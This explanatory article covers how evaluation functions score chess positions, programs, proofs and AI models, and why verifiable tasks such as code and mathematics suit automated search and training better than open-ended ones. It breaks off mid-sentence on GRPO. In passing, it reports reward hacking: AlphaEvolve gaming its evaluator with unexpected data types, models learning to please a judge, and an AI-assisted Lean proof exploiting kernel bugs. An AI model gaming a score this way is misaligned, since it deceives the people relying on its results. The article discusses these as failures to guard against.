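# Scoring general intelligence: why one number works for code and mathematics but not for open-ended capability

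## What is an evaluation function, and what must it do?

An evaluation function is a rule that gives each candidate a single number meant to indicate how good it is. The candidates can be positions in a game, computer programs, mathematical proofs or whole artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A computer can use this rule to score many candidates and keep the best, and much of modern AI depends on some version of this procedure. It works well for code and mathematics, where a machine can check results easily and reliably. Researchers have not agreed on an evaluation function for general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to do well across the whole range of intellectual work.

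### A chess position, a sorting program and an essay

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives an early and clear account of evaluation functions. Some games have an exact one. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from piles. To evaluate a position, you can write the number of matches in each pile in binary, stack the numbers as if to add them, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches (01, 10 and 11 in binary) give two ones in each column, so the player about to move is in a losing position.

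Chess has an exact function too, in principle: +1 for a position that White can force to a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Computing it means following every line of play to the end. Shannon put the number of lines from the opening position at about 10<sup>120</sup>, which would take a machine checking one per microsecond more than 10<sup>90</sup> years. So Shannon settled for an approximation, built from what good players already believed about positions:

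$$\text{score} = 200\,\Delta_K + 9\,\Delta_Q + 5\,\Delta_R + 3\,\Delta_B + 3\,\Delta_N + \Delta_P - 0.5\,\Delta_W + 0.1\,\Delta_M + \dots$$

Each Δ is White's count of something minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. W is the combined count of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. If White is a rook ahead, Black is two pawns ahead, and White has 30 legal moves to Black's 25, the score is 5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, other things being equal. The weights 0.5 and 0.1 were Shannon's rough guesses, and the weight of 200 only ensures that losing the king outweighs everything else.

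The machine uses this formula by looking ahead. For each of its possible moves, it assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the machine, and it plays the move whose worst outcome is best. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves with worst outcomes of +1, −7 and −6, so it plays the first. The formula is meaningful only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, it gives White a nine-point lead that disappears when Black recaptures on the next move.

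Suppose a programmer wants a fast program for sorting lists of numbers. The evaluation function runs each candidate on, say, 1,000 test lists and rejects it if any output is out of order, is missing a number or has an extra one. Otherwise, it returns the total running time, where lower is better. It can score a program without anyone understanding how the program works. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to improve them, requires its user to supply this kind of function. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it, the function receives a program, runs it and returns one or more scores.

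A teacher can also give an essay a number, such as 14 out of 20, but most of the rule behind that number is in the teacher's head. A colleague may give the same essay 11, and rereading it won't necessarily show which of them made a mistake. Written criteria help only partly, because someone still has to judge what earns "five marks for the quality of the argument", and a very good essay may do something the criteria's writer never thought of.

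### Measuring, steering and setting a limit

People use evaluation functions to measure a system, to steer a search or a training run, and to set a limit that a developer agrees not to cross. A function can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

The most familiar use of an evaluation function is measuring. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and one of the best known, MMLU, consists of four-option exam questions in dozens of subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, when MMLU came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% and the older GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which limits legitimate scores to around 93%, and AI companies no longer report MMLU results. A benchmark used for measuring therefore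 needs to be hard enough that better models can still score higher. It can be slow and expensive, since nobody has to run it very often.

The score also has to mean what people take it to mean. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, contrast a program that detects a rare disease with a general-purpose model. Everyone knows that a good score for the disease detector should mean it finds the disease where it is present and raises few false alarms. Plain accuracy would be a poor choice, because if one patient in a thousand has the disease, a program that never reports it is right 99.9% of the time. For a general-purpose model, a benchmark average usually stands in for some capability that nobody has defined. Jo and Wilson acknowledge a rival view, that benchmarks are engineering tools for quick iteration and some vagueness is an acceptable tradeoff. That may be right inside a development team,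 but the vagueness becomes a problem when somebody reuses the same number as evidence of how capable a system is.

Steering makes other demands. A search over programs looks for the one with the highest score, which *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes as

$$p^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{p \in \mathcal{P}} V(p),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible programs and $V$ is the evaluation function. AlphaEvolve pursues this by imitating natural selection. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and the evaluation function plays the part of fitness. Because the function runs on every candidate, it has to be fast and automatic. It should also register small improvements, since a search among candidates that all score zero has nothing to go on. It doesn't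 have to be right in absolute terms. Multiply every coefficient in Shannon's formula by ten and the machine plays exactly the same moves.

Training a neural network is also steering, but it changes the network's internal settings rather than the text of a program. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text. The loss at each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, over an enormous number of tokens. The average loss per token is the pretraining loss, and its exponential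 is perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes the process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. In a remark on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likens it to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task many times, the evaluation function scores each complete attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the model writes 16 sorting programs and three pass the tests, training shifts it towards writing programs like those three. If none pass, a pass-or-fail test gives them all the same score,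 so the algorithm has no basis for favouring any of them. Researchers need to supply a way of scoring attempts, but not an example solution. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants. When the score comes from an automatic checker, such as a test suite or a proof checker, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

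Some developers set limits by publishing safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider too dangerous without further safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes this practice. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some concrete milestone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the proposal includes no figure for the first limit and no starting date.

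When a score is used to limit training, its absolute value matters a great deal and has to mean the same thing at every company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that per-token perplexity isn't comparable across companies, because they split text into tokens differently. The incentives also reverse, since a developer close to a limit gains if its model looks weaker, whereas a candidate in a search gains from looking better than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately crude example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still favour the proposal, but think it would need a reasonable third party to adjudicate, as well as either good faith or competent auditors.

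A score used to set a limit must also do more than be right on average. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that companies defend their decisions to release models partly by pointing to upper bounds on the risk, and an upper bound fails if it is sometimes too low. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but, for similar reasons, sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

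### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

How well a score can do any of this depends on the task. A task is verifiable if an agreed procedure can check its results quickly and reliably, using few resources. A task is open-ended if nobody can fully specify good results in advance, so someone has to judge them. These are the ends of a scale, with sorting near the verifiable end and the essay near the open-ended end. Chess is mixed, since the rules determine who has won a finished game, but a position in the middle of a game has to be estimated. Commissioned software is also mixed, because tests can establish that it returns the right outputs, but someone still has to judge whether it is readable or whether it was what the client needed.

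Answers can vary in quality by degrees whether or not that quality can be measured. Shannon hoped that chess would lead to progress on other problems whose solutions have "a continuous range of 'quality'", and the examples included designing electrical filters and orchestrating a melody. An engineer can measure how well a filter works, but no instrument can do the same for an orchestration. The running time of a sorting program also comes in degrees and, like a filter's performance, can be measured.

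Automated search works only where results can be scored. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* describes this as a limit on systems like AlphaEvolve, which can do science only in domains with evaluators. It lists algorithms, proofs, code and compiler optimisation among the suitable domains.

### Three problems

Extending these examples to a score for general intelligence means solving three problems. The first is scoring each piece of work. The second is combining the scores from different kinds of tasks into one number. The third is keeping that number accurate when a search or training run optimizes for it, or when a company has a stake in the result.

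A sorting program is mostly easy to score. One pass through the output shows whether it is in order, a count shows whether anything is missing, and a clock measures how long the program took. Combining these results is also simple, because an incorrect program fails and correct ones are compared only on time. The programmer does have to decide how many of the test lists should be long and how many should be nearly sorted already, but can settle this by looking at the lists the program will have to sort in use.

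Keeping the score truthful is harder, even here. A candidate could simply store the answers to the 1,000 test lists, which would make it very fast but useless for anything else. Generating new lists for every run prevents this, but other exploits remain. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that it sometimes finds programs that get an undeserved high score by returning an unexpected type of data. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), an account of using AlphaEvolve in algebraic geometry, concludes that the system optimises whatever the scoring code measures, so the meaning of a result depends on the test cases, the penalties and even the stopping rule. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the real goal) tends to stop tracking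 that goal once something optimises the proxy.

Scoring general intelligence raises all three problems. Many of the tasks it covers, such as writing a research plan, advising a worried patient, or negotiating, resemble the essay.

Combining the scores requires choosing weights, and the choice can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in writing, and another scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, the second model wins, 72.5 to 70. If mathematics counts double, the first wins, 76.7 to 71.7. Shannon's formula also weighs unlike things against each other, counting a rook as five pawns, but a programmer can try other weights and see which ones win more games. No one has an equivalent of winning the game for general intelligence, so it is hard to see how anyone would correct a bad choice of weights.

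The same answers can earn a model different scores, depending on the theory of capability used to analyse them. Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source language models on eight tasks and analysed the answers under several such theories. Two of the analyses broke performance down into skills. The one that included world knowledge as a separate skill gave the models markedly higher scores for social reasoning, because it could attribute some of their wrong answers to a lack of world knowledge.

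A score for general intelligence would be hard to keep accurate, because once people accepted it, they would start training systems to raise it and advertising the results. Fresh test cases help with this problem in sorting, but they help much less here. New essay questions are easy to write, but each new essay needs a judge, and a system can learn during training to please the judge.

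## Why can a machine check code and mathematics?

Code and mathematics mostly avoid the trouble with judges because a program can check the results. This checker can be a proof assistant, a test suite, a formula that scores solutions, or a list of correct answers. Each kind of checker guarantees something different about the results it accepts, and each leaves something unchecked.

### Four kinds of checker

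A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one named Lean. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person or language model writes the statement in Lean's language and defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof is usually written as a series of short commands (tactics) that simplify an expression or split a problem into cases. Lean expands these commands into a proof object, which spells out every inference. For a = k + k and b = m + m, the proof object has to give a number whose double is a + b, namely k + m, and derive (k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m) from the rules of addition. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks that each inference follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. It would reject the proof if the number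 given were k × m instead.

With this design, according to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a faulty tactic can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. An accepted proof therefore guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A user still has to make sure that the proof doesn't add an axiom that assumes the result, or use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, checks for both by comparing a solution with a trusted copy of the statement and a list of permitted axioms.

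The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. A separately written kernel, nanoda, also accepted the proof, because Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug.

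The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. De Moura drew the opposite lesson, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. Both points seem fair. Two kernels are unlikely to fail on the same proof by accident, but a system that searches for anything both will accept may find a way to combine their bugs, as Kumar's proof did.

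Lean's developers fixed the bug within days and have since made rechecking easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that runs a proof through four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, and proved that the kernel cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Users still have to trust the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so the developers also made a version in another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs.

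A test suite gives a much weaker guarantee. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, the model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). According to Epoch AI, the benchmark then runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the human fix and must now pass, and the other passed before and must keep passing. The model doesn't see the tests, so it can't write code just to fit them. A pass means only that the program behaved correctly on the tested inputs. If a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests try only (1, 2) and (3, 5), a function that always returns the second number will pass.

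Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed correct solutions, and others covered so little that incomplete fixes passed. Thin coverage was the problem engineers identified most often, in 9.4% of the tasks, while an automated review found it in only 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro.

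A numerical objective gives a solution a score rather than a pass or fail. For example, the usual way of multiplying two 2 × 2 tables of numbers (matrices) takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A checker can expand the formulas in a proposed method, reject the method if they don't match the correct product, and otherwise count the multiplications. This guarantees that the method is correct and uses the number of multiplications counted. It doesn't establish that seven is the minimum, which took a separate proof, or that the method runs faster on a real computer. Strassen's original method needs 18 additions where the usual one needs four, so the count of multiplications is only a proxy for speed.

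An answer key is the simplest checker. For a competition problem, a program compares the final answer with the one on file and doesn't examine the reasoning. A student who "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and earns full marks. The key can also be wrong. A more basic limit is that somebody must already know the answer, so a key can help train or test a model but can't confirm a new discovery. The other three checkers can score a result that nobody has seen before.

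### When checking is easier than solving

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Preparation can make checking easier, since an answer key or a thorough test suite only has to be written once and each new attempt then takes very little work to check.

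Wei lists five conditions that make it easier to train AI on a task: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of work.

| Condition | Lean proof | Software patch | Business plan | New scientific hypothesis |
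|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes, given the formal statement | Mostly on behaviour, less on style | Little | Mostly: its predictions should come true |
| Checking in seconds | Often | Often, once tests exist | No, it can take years | Rarely |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | No | Only with many laboratories or a good simulation |
| Result tracks quality | Very closely, for correctness | As closely as the tests allow | Poorly, because luck matters | Depends on the experiment |
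| Ranking by degree | No, accept or reject | Partly, by tests passed | Yes, by eventual profit | Partly, by accuracy of prediction |

The Lean proof meets the first four conditions almost perfectly, although very large proofs can be slow to check. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. The blogger ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The business plan does well on the one condition that the proof fails, because its profit is a number, but it does badly on most of the others. The profit isn't known for years, and it depends on competitors, interest rates and luck. An investor can score the plan today, but that score is a judgement about the future, and other investors may disagree. Scientific hypotheses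 vary too much for a single verdict. A hypothesis about how to speed up a program may take minutes to test, while one about diet may take a decade.

Wei derives "verifier's law" from these conditions: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei reasons that a fast, reliable checker lets a training run make many well-informed adjustments to a network. As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The record is therefore a weak test of the law, because it contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The word "proportional" is also imprecise, since verifiability has no established unit.

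In a blog post on the limits of verifiability, Keles argues that training needs "verifiable progress", meaning that the checker has to give information about which of two imperfect attempts is better. Keles's example is prime factorisation. A computer can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors and comparing the result with the original number. But a model that guesses the factors of a large number incorrectly learns almost nothing about how to improve, because the check doesn't show how close the guess was. Keles overstates the difficulty a little, since known factoring algorithms are far better than trial and error, but the point about feedback holds.

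Wei partly anticipates this objection in the fifth condition. When a checker only accepts or rejects answers, Wei suggests averaging the results over many problems, so a model that solves 30 out of 100 scores higher than one that solves 20. This works for Lean proofs because theorems range from trivial to very hard, and a model can start with the ones it can already sometimes prove. Averaging doesn't help if every attempt at every problem fails.

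### Is checking easier in general?

Much of the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from computer science. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP, but most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. This is little evidence about problems in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

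Outside that class, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, as with one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

One reply is that nobody who delegates work needs a checker that can handle every program. If a supplier delivers a program so convoluted that you can't tell whether it stops, you can send it back and ask for a simpler one. You can also ask for evidence that makes the work easier to check. It is hard to tell whether a number is the product of two large primes, but if the supplier also gives you the primes, you can quickly test that both are prime and that they multiply to the number. Similarly, it is easy to check that a program stops if it comes with a machine-readable proof.

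This reply is weaker if the supplier is trying to fool you. A program with a hidden security flaw may look clean and simple, giving you no reason to send it back. To be sure it is safe, you need to show that no input will break it, which is much harder than showing that one particular input does. Defenders of the intuition answer that a second reviewer, possibly another AI system, can search for flaws, and that you can usually confirm a specific flaw once someone points it out. That helps, but a reviewer who finds no flaws may have missed some. It is also hard to say how common such cases are, since people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are very hard to verify.

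The halting example refutes the general claim, but it doesn't count against checking proofs or well-specified code. Mathematicians give evidence in a strict format, the proof, in which every step can be inspected, and Lean makes proofs readable by machine. Tests are a partial equivalent for software. A proof that a program meets its specification is a stronger one, but such proofs are rare. A business plan contains arguments and forecasts, but no procedure can confirm from them that the business will succeed.

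### What a checked proof leaves open

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether the statement expresses what the author meant. The Xena Project gives the example of a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. It is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because writing down a false statement is not an error.

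An expert could spot a mistake in a two-line definition, but modern theorems can depend on thousands of lines of definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means. The company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups (the building blocks of all finite groups) has about 5,600 lines of relevant definitions. The Xena Project reported having met no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

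Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena Project, in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem corresponds to a corollary in the paper. Xena Project therefore recommends four questions for anyone who reads that a proof "is checked in Lean", which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists: whether the formal statement matches the written one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

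Even when a Lean proof has the right statement, it may not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating an argument into Lean can change the argument's meaning until it compiles. They examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or build on it, but it doesn't by itself cast doubt on the theorem, since a Lean proof of the right statement establishes the result even if it differs from the written proof.

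The Yang–Mills proof shows how much expert work can remain after a computer has checked every step. Quantum Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the forces between elementary particles, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced a Lean proof of this in October 2026, and a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, took on its review. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had explained the background to the problem in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, which he wrote with Edward Witten.

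On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal treatment. By 25 November they had finished with the first submission. They wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, much as proving that some four-wheeled vehicle exists doesn't prove that a car does. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

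The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. A kernel cannot check this, because a Lean file records which results a proof uses but not who first had the idea. The same problem arose over Navier–Stokes. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague at Anthropic had worked privately on related problems for about a year, and that their accounts of conversations with OpenAI differ from the company's. OpenAI had released a Lean version of its proof, but this could not help settle the dispute.

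A proof assistant's kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is important. It applies the same rules to a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as to a proof about Yang–Mills theory. Some mathematicians also question whether companies should produce such results at all. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects that mathematicians did not ask for this work, and that OpenAI ignored an advisory group's request not to test advanced problems on internal models. Correct proofs don't resolve this disagreement about what mathematics is for.

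### Code that passes its tests

The maintainers of a software project decide what goes into it, and they care about more than whether the tests pass. The research organisation METR measured the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch (add it to the project) or request changes, and gave the main reason for any refusal. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it.

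Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the practical maximum, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the automated tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

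Some refusals were about code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, maintainers found patches that broke other parts of the program, and patches that did not fix the original problem even though every test passed. Valid fixes rarely failed the tests. In a small sample of failed patches covering 27 problems, maintainers found a valid fix for only one problem.

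METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The comparison favoured the models in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although a real project would usually require tests. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools.

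It is less clear whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. An earlier METR comparison doesn't help much with the trend, because it covered one model, METR's own staff did the reviewing, and its 18 tasks were much larger. The human fixes for those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the new study. The newest model in either comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap for current models could be quite different.

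## How does automated search turn a score into new results?

A checker makes it practical to attempt the same problem hundreds of times, because it can discard the failures automatically. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in one attempt out of 100. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 0.7%, so there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is right, and an exact checker will find it. Repeated attempts therefore make the model a dependable way to prove the theorem, but they take 500 times as much compute as a single attempt.

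This works much less well if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. On average, 500 attempts include 5 right answers and 495 wrong ones, and the checker accepts all 5 of the former and about 5 of the latter. Only about half of what it accepts is right. If $p$ is the share of attempts that are right and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes, then

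$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

If one attempt in 1,000 is right, this share falls to about 9%. Making more attempts doesn't raise it. With 5,000 attempts there is again a 99.3% chance of at least one right answer, but the checker also accepts about 50 wrong ones. So the harder the problem is for the model, the more accurate the checker has to be. A second checker with the same error rate would raise the share from 9% to 91% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but it would add nothing if both made the same mistakes, as two test suites might if the people who wrote them misread the task in the same way.

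The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and attempts by one model often aren't. If the proof needs an idea that the model never has, 500 attempts can all fail for the same reason. Anthropic describes a case from research on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After a researcher told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (copies of the model, each with its own part of the work), which studied the problem in much more depth. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the function and reviewed one another's work. Claude then found a new result.

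### Evolving a program

Evolutionary search makes each attempt build on earlier ones. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in January 2024, did this with short programs. The card game Set helps illustrate its best-known result. Each card has four features, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The largest collection without a set has 20 of the 81 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and nobody knows how large a collection without a set could be.

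In FunSearch, a language model wrote a function that gave every card a priority. Fixed code then went through the cards in that order and kept each one that didn't complete a set with two cards it had already kept. The score was the number of cards kept. FunSearch reached 512, and the previous record was 496. Anyone can check that no three of the 512 cards form a set, without knowing why the priority function works.

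AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to whole codebases. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the loop, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator.
2. The system picks some programs from its database and builds a prompt around them.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the code.
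4. The system compiles the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. If the program is correct and ranks near the top, it joins the database, and the system returns to step 2.

In step 3, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses a fast model to try many ideas and a stronger one to make occasional, better suggestions.

A database that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill with near-copies of one program, and the search would get stuck if that approach could not be improved further. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve can keep several populations ("islands") that evolve largely apart. It can also group programs by a property such as length and keep the best in each group, so a short program survives even if a long one currently scores higher.

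The loop can work without Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### What the search needs from its score

Google sells access to AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* asks customers to score solutions with a single number that always goes up when a solution gets better. To reduce a program's delay, for example, a customer would use the negative of the delay as the score. The same solution must always get the same score, and a program has to compute it, so AlphaEvolve can't search if a person must judge each solution.

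The score also has to separate bad candidates from slightly less bad ones. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* takes the example of a program that plays matches in a tournament. If the score is the number of matches won, many candidates tie, and the search can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The documentation recommends adding partial credit:

$$\text{score} = \text{matches won} + w \cdot \frac{\text{points scored}}{\text{points possible}}, \qquad w < 1.$$

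Suppose programs A and B each win three matches, with 40% and 60% of the possible points, and program C wins four matches with 30%. With $w = 0.5$, they score 3.2, 3.3 and 4.15, so B ranks above A and C still comes first. With $w = 5$, they score 5, 6 and 5.5, so B overtakes C, and the search starts to favour programs that gain many points in matches they lose. Keeping $w$ below 1 ensures an extra win always counts for more than any number of points.

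Google Cloud advises against giving partial credit for correctness. A wrong program should get a failing score however fast it is, since otherwise the search may trade correctness for speed. Customers can also return several scores, such as accuracy and delay, and AlphaEvolve will keep programs that do well on different ones. Google Cloud recommends keeping to three to five scores. With more, almost every program is best at some combination of them, and the search loses direction.

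Since the evaluator runs on every candidate, Google Cloud recommends keeping each run to about 10 minutes and saving expensive tests for promising candidates. Researchers sometimes accept much slower runs. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for upper bounds on ω, a number that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices has to grow as they get larger. Each version took about five hours on one graphics processor, so new versions started from the best solution their parent had found to avoid wasting that time. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, but the researchers calculated the final bound separately in exact fractions. Rounding errors could therefore affect the search without making the final bound false.

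The documentation does describe a method for matters of taste. An expert picks the better solution in each of a set of pairs, a statistical model learns to predict those choices, and AlphaEvolve then uses the model's predictions as the score for its search. Google Cloud prefers this to having a language model grade every candidate against a rubric (a written list of criteria), which it calls "slow, noisy, and quick to reward-hack". The workaround is sensible, but the expert has compared only solutions that existed at the time, and the search is meant to produce different ones. The model's predictions may be poor for these new solutions, which is one way that overoptimisation begins.

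Even for mathematical problems, writing a good evaluator can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions. They discovered many of these only after seeing what the early searches produced.

### Training on a checker's verdicts

In an evolutionary search, the language model stays the same and the programs improve. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the model itself. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at a problem, and the checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

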